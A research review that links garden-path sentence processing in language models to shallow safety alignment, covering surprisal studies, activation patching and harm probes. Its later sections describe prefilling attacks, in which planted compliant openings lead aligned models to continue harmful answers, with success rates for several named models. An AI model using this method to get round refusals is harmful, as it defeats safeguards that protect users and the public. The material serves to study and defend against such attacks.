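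Keeping fewer analyses increased the predicted delay, which was largest with somewhere between two and ten. With only one, the analyses were so poor that the disambiguating word was about equally unlikely in the ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. No setting came close to the human delays. When the researchers removed every analysis that fitted the correct reading, leaving only the wrong one, the predicted delay was still far too small. The models gave the disambiguating word too much probability even on a reading that made it ungrammatical. The number of open readings therefore can't explain most of the gap.

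Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, compared the eye movements of 368 people with 409 sets of surprisal estimates. When readers moved straight on from the disambiguating word, they spent 17 milliseconds longer on it than in the control sentences, and GPT-2's surprisal predicted 12 milliseconds. But the garden path made people look back 92% more often, while the largest increase any of the main models predicted was 8%. Larger models with more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects and so matched people less well. The researchers conclude that surprisal captures routine reading but misses the difficulty of detecting or correcting an error.

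*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes models that researchers fine-tuned on garden-path sentences to bring their surprisal closer to human reading times. The models then predicted people's delays on new garden-path sentences and kept their general language abilities. Language models therefore don't have to underestimate these delays, but a model could learn to reproduce them without any process resembling human repair.

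Whether a model reads in one direction or both also matters. Chat assistants are causal models, which predict each word from the words before it. Masked models such as BERT fill in a hidden word using the words on both sides. Baitalik and Datta (2026), in *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, compared the two types on 100 pairs of garden-path and control sentences. At the disambiguating word, the garden path raised surprisal by an average of 3.09 in causal models and 1.32 in masked ones. For sentences like the one about the deer, the increases were 6.18 and 2.51.

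A masked model has "into the woods" in its input when it scores "ran", which probably makes "ran" less surprising. Baitalik and Datta warn that the two kinds of score aren't on the same scale, and only two causal models, both versions of GPT-2, passed their checks for faulty output. Still, the comparison fits the difference in design, since only a masked model can use "ran" when it computes its representation of "the deer".

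### What models answer about the deer

A model can detect that something is wrong with a sentence and still misunderstand it. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and models the same questions. People read each sentence one word at a time and had five seconds to answer a single question. They were right 95.4% of the time on simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", but 37.0% on questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?"

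The researchers tested three explanations, which could all be true at once:

- The grammar is hard to reanalyse. If so, people should do better when the clauses are reversed, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted."
- People assume that the man hunted the deer because deer are a likely thing to hunt. Replacing the deer with a child should then help.
- "Hunted" leaves people looking for something that was hunted. A verb like "washed" should cause fewer errors, because a boy can simply wash himself.

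The human results supported all three, and plausibility had a larger effect than grammar. For sentences with a plausible object, like the deer one, reversing the clauses brought only a small improvement, which was not statistically significant. Many people therefore say that the man hunted the deer because it is a reasonable guess, whether or not the sentence misled them. The researchers counted "no" as right and "yes" as wrong, although the strictly correct answer is "not necessarily".

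Models showed a similar pattern of errors even though the prompt contained both the whole sentence and the question. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%. Larger models were more like people in which sentences they found difficult. Models also had more trouble splitting a garden-path sentence into two correct statements than splitting the reversed version. The image generator DALL-E 3, given "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", drew the boy washing the dog.

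The same team tested 31 models on seven difficult sentence structures in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on four types of garden-path sentence and 93.7% on the other structures, which included sentences with several nested clauses. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that nested clauses mainly strain working memory, which models have plenty of, while garden paths require discarding an interpretation. They have not tested this explanation, and GPT-5's results on the control sentences complicate it:

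| Example of the garden-path type | Correct on garden path | Correct on control | Gain on garden path from more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 32% | 27% | 55 points |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | 45% | 53% | 47 points |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | 45% | 80% | 36 points |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | 65% | 98% | 29 points |

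In the first type, GPT-5 did slightly worse on the control, where the clauses were reversed and nothing misled it, than on the garden-path sentences, so the garden path can't explain most of its errors on this type. It may have been guessing what was likely, or answering a looser question than the researchers intended. In the last two types the controls were much easier, so the misleading structure probably caused many of the errors.

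Setting GPT-5's reasoning effort to high instead of low raised its score on the deer type from 32% to 87% (last column), but reasoning made some small models worse. Developers have since replaced many of the models in both studies, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the problem with the control would affect a test of any model.

A comma provides a better control, because it removes the garden path without changing the order of the clauses. Ding used the sentences from Christianson and colleagues' experiments and found that models said the man hunted the deer much more often without the comma than with it, and more often still when the description of the deer was longer. This matches the human pattern and is harder to explain as ordinary guessing.

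### Both readings inside the model

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to see whether a model represents one reading or several. These break a model's internal states into many separate features, some of which respond to something recognisable, such as nouns that are objects. The researchers gave Pythia-70M, a very small model, openings such as "After the politician signed the bill", where the bill may be what the politician signed or the subject of a new clause.

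Features for both readings were active at once, and they affected the model's output. When the researchers switched off the object features and turned up the subject features, the model came to favour words that continued the less likely reading. A separate method, which estimates the grammatical relation between two words from the model's internal states, also gave some probability to each reading.

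Hanna and Mueller then used a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, to study what happens after the sentence is complete. It answered 71% to 83% of follow-up questions correctly, depending on the type of sentence. If the model answered by repairing its first analysis, it should have reused the grammatical features that had guided its predictions, and if it reanalysed the sentence from scratch, it should have built new ones. They found almost no sign of either. The features that influenced its predictions and those that influenced its answers overlapped by 0% for one type of sentence and 0.2% for the other. Many of the features behind the answers were unrelated to grammar, and some simply promoted "yes" in response to phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

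The features identified in the study only partly explained the models' behaviour, and both models are small, so the study could have missed a repair process. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a correct answer as proof of revision, because a model may output "no" for reasons unrelated to how it analysed the sentence.

### What the deer sentence leaves behind

Ding's study of 24 open models avoids this problem by measuring whether the garden-path sentence changes how a model continues an unrelated sentence, rather than asking the model about the deer.

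The model computes its states for "the deer" before it reaches "ran". Up to that point the sentence is the same as "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the deer really is the object, so the states are identical too. When the model processes text after the sentence, it can draw on these states or on the later, corrected ones.

To find out which it uses, Ding had each model read the deer sentence and then scored two versions of a new opening, which differ only in where the comma goes:

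$$L = \log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

A higher $L$ means the model is more likely to make the baby the object of "washed". If the abandoned reading of the deer sentence still influences the model, it should raise $L$.

Two other properties of the deer sentence could also raise $L$. It has no comma, which the model may copy, and its verb often takes an object. Ding therefore compared four versions of the sentence:

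| | Verb that can take an object | Verb that can't |
|---|---|---|
| No comma | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. |
| Comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |

Only the top left version sets up the wrong reading and then overturns it. Ding calculated how much $L$ changed from "slept" to "hunted" without a comma, and subtracted the same change with a comma:

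$$A = (L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}})_{\text{no comma}} - (L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}})_{\text{comma}}$$

Ding calls what is left the residue of the abandoned reading. Across 22 models it averaged 0.72 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the odds of making the baby an object roughly doubled. The garden-path sentence had 76% of the effect of the version with "it ran", where the deer really is the object.

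The residue was positive in all 22 models, and clearly above zero in 21. It also appeared in all the models tested on two further sets of sentences, though on one set the median was only half as large, at 0.36 nats. In 12 models, Ding also sampled continuations of "While the nurse washed". The residue raised by an average of 5 percentage points the share of continuations that gave "washed" an object.

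Further controls ruled out simpler explanations for most of the effect. In "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", the comma is missing but "they" can't be an object. If models were only copying the punctuation, this sentence should have had as large an effect as the original, but its effect was clearly smaller. The words "hunted the deer" might have an effect just by appearing together, so Ding tried "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", where the deer can't be what was hunted. The residue fell to 12% of its usual size in the median model but only to 45% in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, so the word sequence itself seems to explain part of the effect in some stronger models.

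The residue is distinct from a wrong answer about the deer. In the ten models that could answer the control questions, the sentences that produced more wrong answers did not leave a larger residue. A model could therefore pass a comprehension test while the abandoned reading still affected its writing.

### Replacing the early states

The residue could come from the states of "the deer" or from something the model computed later. To find out which, Ding used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal states with states from a different input to see what changes. Ding took the states of "the deer" from the version with a comma, where the deer is already the subject, and put them into the garden-path sentence. The words stayed the same, but the model now processed later text using states that encoded the correct reading.

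Replacing the early states left 37% of the residue on average across nine models, and about 1% in the two largest (32 and 70 billion parameters). The estimates for those two are imprecise, and the true figure could be as high as 22%. Replacing the states of "ran into the woods" instead left the residue essentially unchanged. In one 8-billion-parameter model, replacing the early states left 71% of the residue, so the early states are not the only source there.

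To check whether the swap had disrupted the model in some way unrelated to grammar, Ding put in states of "the deer" from another context in which the model had also read the deer as the object. Between 70% and 111% of the residue remained, so the residue depends mainly on the reading that the states encode. In two models, replacing the states only in the upper half of the network had no effect, apparently because their information had already reached the later text through the lower and middle layers.

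A transformer's design guarantees that the early states stay in the context, but a model could have learned to ignore them and rely on the newer, corrected ones. In this experiment, the largest models tested relied almost entirely on the early states for this kind of choice.

### A second effect in the opposite direction

The deer sentence also makes its correct structure more likely in later text, an effect Ding calls the adaptation. It shows most clearly in the probability a model gives to "cried" in "While the nurse washed the baby cried", another garden path with the same structure. The residue should make "cried" less likely, because it strengthens the reading in which the nurse washes the baby, while the adaptation should make it more likely, because the model has just processed a sentence with this structure. On average the two effects nearly cancelled out, leaving "cried" more likely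 in some models and less likely in others.

The residue was larger when the model had more strongly expected an object after the first verb. In 21 of 22 models, the adaptation instead grew with how surprising the disambiguating word was. Ding also changed only the ending of each sentence. More surprising endings increased adaptation in the three models where Ding had predicted an increase, and made almost no difference in the two where Ding had predicted none.

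Patching supports the distinction. In all nine models, replacing the internal states for "the deer" made the model less likely to predict an object in the new sentence, while replacing those for "ran into the woods" made it more likely to predict one. The two effects on later text therefore come from different parts of the same sentence.

Models' tendency to write more garden-path sentences after reading one can hide a lingering first reading from a simpler test. In the human study that inspired this work, people completed sentences aloud and gave the verb an object slightly more often after a garden path than after the same sentence with a comma. Llama-3.1-70B did so 17.6 percentage points less often after the garden path. But models often continued a garden-path sentence with another one, in up to 29% of continuations, compared with at most 2.4% after the version with a comma. When Ding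 excluded those continuations, all 12 models produced more objects after the garden path. With them included, most of the larger models appeared to have dropped the first reading.

### Statements that the text explicitly corrects

The deer sentence contains no statement that the first reading was wrong, so Ding also tested explicit corrections, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The model then had to continue "To confirm, the meeting is on". The 200 items used ten templates, on topics such as a person's job or an object's location.

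Mentioning Thursday at all could make it more likely, so the control version began with a sentence about something else, "The dinner is on Thursday." In eight of nine models, Thursday was more likely relative to Monday when it had been the meeting's original day than in the control. The difference was between 0.6 and 2.3 nats, which multiplies the odds by roughly two to ten. In the ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Thursday became less likely relative to Monday.

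Ding describes the eight models as still preferring a value after its correction, which could mislead readers. The experiment measures a shift relative to the control. A model can show that shift and still give Monday a much higher probability than the wrong day, so the result doesn't mean that the eight models would answer incorrectly.

The old value reached the answer by different routes in different models. Ding blocked particular positions in the text from attending to others. In three models, including the two largest, the pull shrank by half or more when the answer could no longer attend to the original statement. In the other six, that block shrank the pull by less than half, if at all, and the pull disappeared only when nothing after the original statement could attend to it. In those models, the old value reached the answer through the words in between, including the correction itself.

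### What follows for a harmful beginning

Suppose a model writes "Sure, here is how" and then objects. Ding's results support only the narrow conclusion that adding a correction does not remove what it corrects. The earlier states remain available, and models can go on using them even when later states encode the correction. If the model behaves like six of the nine in Ding's results, erasing only the stored states of the harmful words might not be enough either, because the states of later words may already carry some of their content. Those later states would have to be recomputed without the harmful words.

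It doesn't follow that the model will return to the harmful answer. Doubling the odds of an outcome raises its probability from 30% to 46%, but from 0.1% only to 0.2%. An influence as large as the one in the deer sentence could therefore matter a lot when a model is undecided and hardly at all when it is firmly refusing. We can't apply the size of an effect on a choice about commas to a choice about safety. An objection might also make further objections more likely, as the adaptation does for sentence structure, and Ding's experiments can't show which influence would be stronger.

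The two cases also differ in what the early states can contain. A model computes the states of "the deer" without any information about "ran", but it has already read the harmful request when it writes "Sure", so the states of its agreement may include information that the request is dangerous.

The evidence has limits even for grammar. Ding tested only English sentences and open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the corrected statements all followed templates. Ding wrote down predictions before each confirmatory experiment, and several failed. For example, sentences meant to strengthen the first reading beforehand did not reliably do so in any of the 11 models, and a prediction about how corrected values persist was wrong. Ding chose the formula for the residue after looking at results from two models, though the effect then held on new sentences. None of the experiments involved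 a harmful request or a refusal.

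## Why does safety training act mainly on the first words of an answer?

Nothing in a transformer's design prevents a model that has written "Sure, here is how" from then refusing. Whether it does depends largely on what it learned in training to do partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues found that the Llama and Gemma models they tested had learned little about what to do there, so they call such alignment shallow.

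### A base model needs only the right opening

Qi and colleagues first planted a few words of refusal at the start of base models' answers, let the models continue, and measured how often the result was harmful:

| Planted opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

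Without a planted opening, the aligned versions of these models gave harmful responses 0% and 2.1% of the time. Planting five words at the start of the answer therefore made each base model about as safe on this test as its aligned version.

A base model is trained on a lot of text in which people decline to do something, and people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do it. More kinds of text can follow "I apologize" alone, which may be why it worked less well.

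Safety training can therefore make a model refuse just by making a few opening words likely, because the base model can already complete a refusal from them. The experiment shows that this shortcut is possible, but not that safety training works this way. To test that, Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base models one token at a time.

### Comparing the two models token by token

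They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. At position $k$ of an answer it is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that point, and $v$ ranges over every token that could come next. For each token, the formula divides the aligned model's probability by the base model's and takes the logarithm, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the aligned model's probabilities. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge.

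Suppose that at each point in an answer, a model either starts refusing or doesn't. At the beginning of the answer, the base model refuses with probability 10% and the aligned model with probability 95%. The KL divergence is then 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90), or about 2 nats. Now suppose that twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the probabilities are 2% and 3%. The divergence is then about 0.002 nats, roughly a thousand times smaller, and the aligned model is hardly more likely to turn back than the base model.

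Qi and colleagues collected a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful instructions from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then compared the aligned and base models' next-token predictions at each position in these answers. For both Llama and Gemma, the predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than later.

Further training of aligned models showed a related pattern. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its harmful-response rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. When the training strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens of the model's answers, the rate rose only to 3.2%.

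Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. The divergence fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones. The late figure is still well above zero, so training had changed the later predictions somewhat. But these changes may have had little to do with safety, because the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned one were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words.

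*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such leftover differences. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so when training adjusts them to change the first few tokens, it also disturbs later predictions. Under the paper's assumptions, these side effects are unrelated to how harmful the answer is. Young therefore recommends measuring both the KL divergence and the probability that the model refuses after a harmful beginning.

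This matters for claims that a new method has made alignment deep. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), for example, describes a method that trains models to reason about safety. As evidence of deep alignment, the paper reports that KL divergence stays high throughout answers on safety data and low on general data. High divergence late in an answer shows that the model has changed there, but not that it is now more likely to refuse.

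### How quickly a harmful beginning takes hold

A more direct test is to plant the start of a harmful answer and see what the model does next. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful responses when it wrote its own opening. When Qi and colleagues planted the first tokens of a harmful answer, the harmful-response rate rose as follows:

| Planted tokens | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
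| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

The first five tokens account for nearly three quarters of the total rise, and going from 20 tokens to 40 made almost no difference. This fits the KL measurements, because if safety training mainly changed the first few predictions, a short harmful beginning is enough to bypass most of its effect.

Even after 40 planted tokens, 43% of the outputs were not harmful, so a model with shallow alignment can still turn back. Some of those outputs may not have been recoveries, though, since an output can also be harmless because it is useless.

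These models are several generations old, but newer ones have the same problem. Bach and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful responses 47.5% of the time after only four planted tokens.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models, with planted beginnings up to thousands of tokens long. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, 25 planted tokens reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusals fell more slowly, but after 100 tokens it refused less than 25% of the time. After 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four test sets.

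Those figures are not directly comparable with the earlier harmful-response rates. Zhang and colleagues looked for phrases such as "I cannot" in the next 50 tokens, so a model that changed the subject or objected later would count as having failed to refuse. The planted text also came from a deliberately misaligned model, whose answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, so the tested models had not written it themselves.

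Larger models may be slightly better at turning back. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, started the answers of open models from 2024 with a short agreeable opening. The refusal rate of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 100% to 3%, and that of the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 98% to 24%. In the Phi-3 family, the rate fell from 100% to 0% for a 3.8-billion-parameter model and from 100% to 15% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Even the larger model in each family usually failed to refuse.

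Developers still test newer models for this weakness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, including resistance to misuse, but slightly worse at resisting planted beginnings. A model can evidently get better at handling harmful requests in general without getting better at recovering from a bad start.

### Training seldom reaches the middle of a harmful answer

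One explanation for shallow alignment is that training includes almost no examples of turning back. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example answers have no natural reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. The examples therefore teach a model to refuse at the start, but not what to do if it has already begun to comply.

Reinforcement learning also has this problem, even though the model generates its own answers and receives a score for each. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful beginning, so training has few opportunities to penalise it for continuing one.

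The probability of a harmful answer has two parts:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{harmful opening}) \times P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid \text{harmful opening})$$

Suppose that before safety training, a model starts with a harmful opening with probability 0.7 and continues it with probability 0.9, so it gives a harmful answer 63% of the time. If training lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to 0.09%. The model now looks very safe in ordinary use, though it still continues nine out of ten harmful openings. Among 10,000 of its own answers, only about ten would contain the opening and give it a chance to learn to recover. If a tester plants the opening, the first probability becomes 1 and the rate of harmful answers rises to 90%.

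Preference training data may also contribute to this focus on the first words. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the differences between preferred and rejected answers are often concentrated in the early tokens. Their finding is about human preferences in general, so it supports this explanation but does not show that it holds for harmful requests in particular.

Some safety training does include the middle of harmful answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For a harmful request, the preferred answer may be a refusal and the rejected one a complete harmful answer. Training is then meant to make the tokens of the harmful answer less likely, including those in the middle. However, such a pair contains no refusal that follows a harmful start, so training still doesn't show the model what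 to write instead.

### When the outcome is already settled

Young gives a mathematical account of the reinforcement-learning case. The analysis concerns training that tries to reduce the expected harm of an answer while keeping the model close to its base model. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. The part of the training signal that comes from position $t$ is

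$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ describes how a small change in each of the model's parameters $\theta$ would affect the probability of the token. The covariance measures how closely that effect varies with the expected harm. Training therefore acts on a token only if the choice of that token affects the answer's expected harm.

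Suppose 30% of a model's answers begin with "Sure" and are always harmful, while the other 70% begin with "I cannot" and never are. If a harmful answer counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, the expected harm is 0.3 before the model writes anything. After the opening it is either 1 or 0, and no later word can change it, so only the opening receives any training signal. Young calls the last position that still affects the outcome the "harm horizon" and proves that the signal beyond it is exactly zero.

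If that condition holds, longer training or a better optimiser will not produce deep alignment. The model already does what the training objective rewards, so any further change would only increase the penalty for moving away from the base model.

In practice, a model that begins with "Sure" sometimes does turn back. Young handles this with harm information, the variance in the final harm that a given token accounts for. Suppose the model in the example turns back at one later point in 10% of the answers that begin with "Sure". The opening then accounts for a variance of about 0.17 and the later point for 0.027, so the later point now has some signal, but much less than the opening.

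Both quantities shrink as the model learns to avoid "Sure". When it writes that opening only once in a thousand answers, they are about 0.0008 and 0.00009. Training then has almost no signal at either point, even though the model still continues nine out of ten harmful openings. This agrees with the simpler explanation from Qi and colleagues, because $G_t$ is an average over beginnings that the model writes itself, so a beginning it almost never writes contributes almost nothing.

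The proof assumes that the harm in a finished text is known, whereas developers usually estimate it with another model, which can be wrong. Young also notes that the result describes which parts of an answer training acts on, not how a model behaves in the rest. A base model may already tend to turn back from some harmful beginnings without safety training.

If training acts where the outcome is decided, moving the decision later should also move the effects of training. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current models as shallowly aligned, reports something like this. Its method has a model write an assessment before producing a token that records its decision. The KL divergence between aligned and unaligned versions of this model was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. Safety training may therefore concentrate on the first words of an ordinary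 answer mainly because a model usually decides there whether to help.

### Why the rest of a refusal may teach the model little

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, which covers both DPO and ordinary training on example refusals. They observe that a base model can already continue a refusal once someone has begun it. If the model already predicts the later words well, training on them changes it little.

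They call the underlying property autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model that predicts one token at a time to continue in the direction the text has already taken. In its strict form, for any small number $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

Lyu and colleagues assume that, for both the refusals and the harmful answers in the training data, the base model predicts each next token with near certainty once enough of the answer is in place.

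To see why certainty limits learning, consider how training changes a single prediction. The model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Let $z_c$ be the logit of the correct token and $p$ its probability. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is

$$-\log p = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to $z_c$ is $p - 1$. Its size determines how strongly training pushes up the correct token's logit.

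Suppose the training example is the refusal "I cannot help with that", and the base model gives the first token a probability of 0.1. The derivative is −0.9, a strong push toward that token. At the last word, the model may give "that" a probability of 0.99, so the derivative is only −0.01 and the push is 90 times weaker.

If we changed only the correct token's logit, with a step size of 1, the probability of the first token would rise from 10% to about 21%, while that of the last token would rise only from 99% to 99.01%. The model therefore learns far more from the first token than from the last, even though both are in the same training example.

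The same reasoning applies to the rejected answers in DPO. Training is meant to lower the probability of harmful tokens, but the gradient on a token's own logit is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If the model is almost certain how a harmful answer continues, training only weakly discourages that continuation. This could explain why including harmful answers in the data doesn't by itself produce deep alignment.

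Lyu and colleagues turn the argument into a theorem. They assume autoregressive consistency, and also that the model's predictions change smoothly with its parameters, that the training gradients stay below a fixed size, and that the learning rate is small enough for the number of training steps. Under these conditions, all predictions after position $t_c$ stay within a chosen distance of the base model's predictions.

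The proof follows training one step at a time. The model starts out nearly certain about late tokens, so a training step changes their probabilities only slightly. This leaves the model still nearly certain about them, which limits the effect of the next step. For a given change in the parameters, the limit on how much late predictions can change includes the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, which is about 0.14 when $\epsilon$ is 0.01.

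The condition on the learning rate makes the theorem less informative, because small enough steps would hardly change even the predictions for the first tokens. The theorem helps to explain shallow alignment only because of the extra factor for late tokens, which is small only when the model is nearly certain.

### Are later words really that predictable?

Lyu and colleagues tested their assumption on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each of 256 harmful instructions with a refusal and a harmful answer, then measured the probability the models gave each next token. For both kinds of answer, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off closer to 0.5 than to 1.

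They describe this as a "soft" version of autoregressive consistency. The exact next word can be hard to predict even when the general direction is clear, because a writer can express the same thing in many ways. After "I cannot", for example, a model may be unsure whether the next word will be "help" or "assist" but almost certain that the refusal will continue.

This is reasonable as a description of language, but it weakens the mathematical argument. At a probability of 0.5, the derivative is −0.5, more than half the size of the −0.9 in the example. A refusal also has many more late tokens than early ones; one that Qi and colleagues quote from Llama-2-7B-Chat is 325 tokens long. And when $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ equals 1, so it no longer lowers the proof's limit on how much late tokens can change. For models like the ones they measured, the theorem therefore doesn't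 establish that training leaves the later predictions unchanged.

Individual tokens could also differ widely from an average of 0.5. Some may be almost certain, such as the second half of a long word, while others are still uncertain. The argument would apply well to the nearly certain tokens but poorly to the rest.

A weaker version of the explanation may still be right. Training on the later words of a refusal could change how the model phrases refusals without having much effect on when it refuses. That would fit the late differences Bach and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1, and their finding that the tokens the base model favoured were mostly stylistic. But this version depends on which meanings the model predicts, while the theorem is about exact tokens.

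Bach and colleagues suggest that training might also favour early tokens because they influence every later prediction. The parameters behind an early token therefore receive training signals from many parts of the answer, while a late token mostly affects its own prediction. This would apply to any training on long texts, so it explains less about safety. They also found that the base model's remaining influence matters in practice. When they penalised, throughout the answer, the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, the harmful-response rate after four planted tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%.

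Under each of these explanations, more training of the same kind should not help much. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on harmful requests paired with ordinary refusals, and the model still gave harmful responses 75.3% of the time after 25 planted tokens and 84.3% after 100. This result doesn't show which explanation is right, because the ordinary refusals contained no harmful beginnings and their later words were also fairly predictable.

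Recovery examples start a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, which trains the model on a situation it would otherwise rarely meet. The first word of the refusal is improbable at that point, so training strongly increases its probability.

Models tend to continue in the same direction even after the start of an answer, and even without safety training. Lyu and colleagues found that a model can also abandon a refusal partway through and give a harmful answer. Kwon found that a planted beginning influences base models in a similar way, which suggests that the tendency comes mainly from ordinary next-token prediction.

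## Does a model still recognise harm after it has begun to comply?

In the deer sentence, "ran" makes the reader reconsider, but a harmful answer need not contain any such word. After the first step of some instructions for picking a lock, the most likely continuation is the second step. Lyu and colleagues found that the later tokens of a harmful answer are more predictable than the first few, so surprisal tends to be low where a model would need a reason to stop.

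Any sign that something is wrong has to come from the content of the answer, and what models write suggests that they recognise it. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed that models sometimes finish a harmful answer and then add a warning that the content is illegal or unethical. To test whether models could make this judgment earlier, they paused answers at various points, added the words "Note that this is", and calculated the probability that the model would continue with "illegal and unethical". In Qwen2.5-7B, checks made during the answer separated harmful from benign answers much better than a single check at the end. The phrase was most probable just as the harmful text appeared. In ordinary use, nobody adds the prompting words and the model keeps following the instructions.

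### Reading harm from internal states

Researchers can also look for the signal in the model's internal states, usually with a linear probe. This is a very simple classifier that takes the state of one token, a list of numbers $h$, and computes

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight from the list $w$, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$. A total of 3 gives a 95% probability that the text is harmful, and a total of −3 gives 5%. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to states from texts they have labelled harmful or harmless, then test the probe on other texts. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model. Moving a state in the direction of $w$ raises the probe's probability of harm.

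Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier could compute something that the model had not. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the technique, describes the common view that a linear probe reveals features the model uses, while a more complex probe may infer features the model doesn't use.

Even a simple probe may detect something other than harm. For example, a question about killing a frozen computer program can sound dangerous even though it is harmless. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold that worked on one dataset also did not work on another.

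### Harm and refusal as separate signals

A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared internal states at two positions: the last token of the user's request, and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it to mark the start of the assistant's turn. They included harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the request, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful, while at the last formatting token they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

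The researchers then steered the models by adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to their internal states. Either direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, the researchers asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

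In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. It may therefore have less to do with deciding to refuse than its name suggests.

Later training can also weaken a model's refusals while its internal signal of harm remains. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fitted harm probes to eight aligned models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions that had received further training on harmless data. This training had weakened refusals in 84 of them. At the end of the request, the probes scored a harmful request above a harmless one in at least 99.87% of pairs in every version, including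 one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

At the last formatting token, the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, and 87% in the others. The more often a model complied, the smaller the separation was. These models still represented the harm, but less of that information was present where the answer begins.

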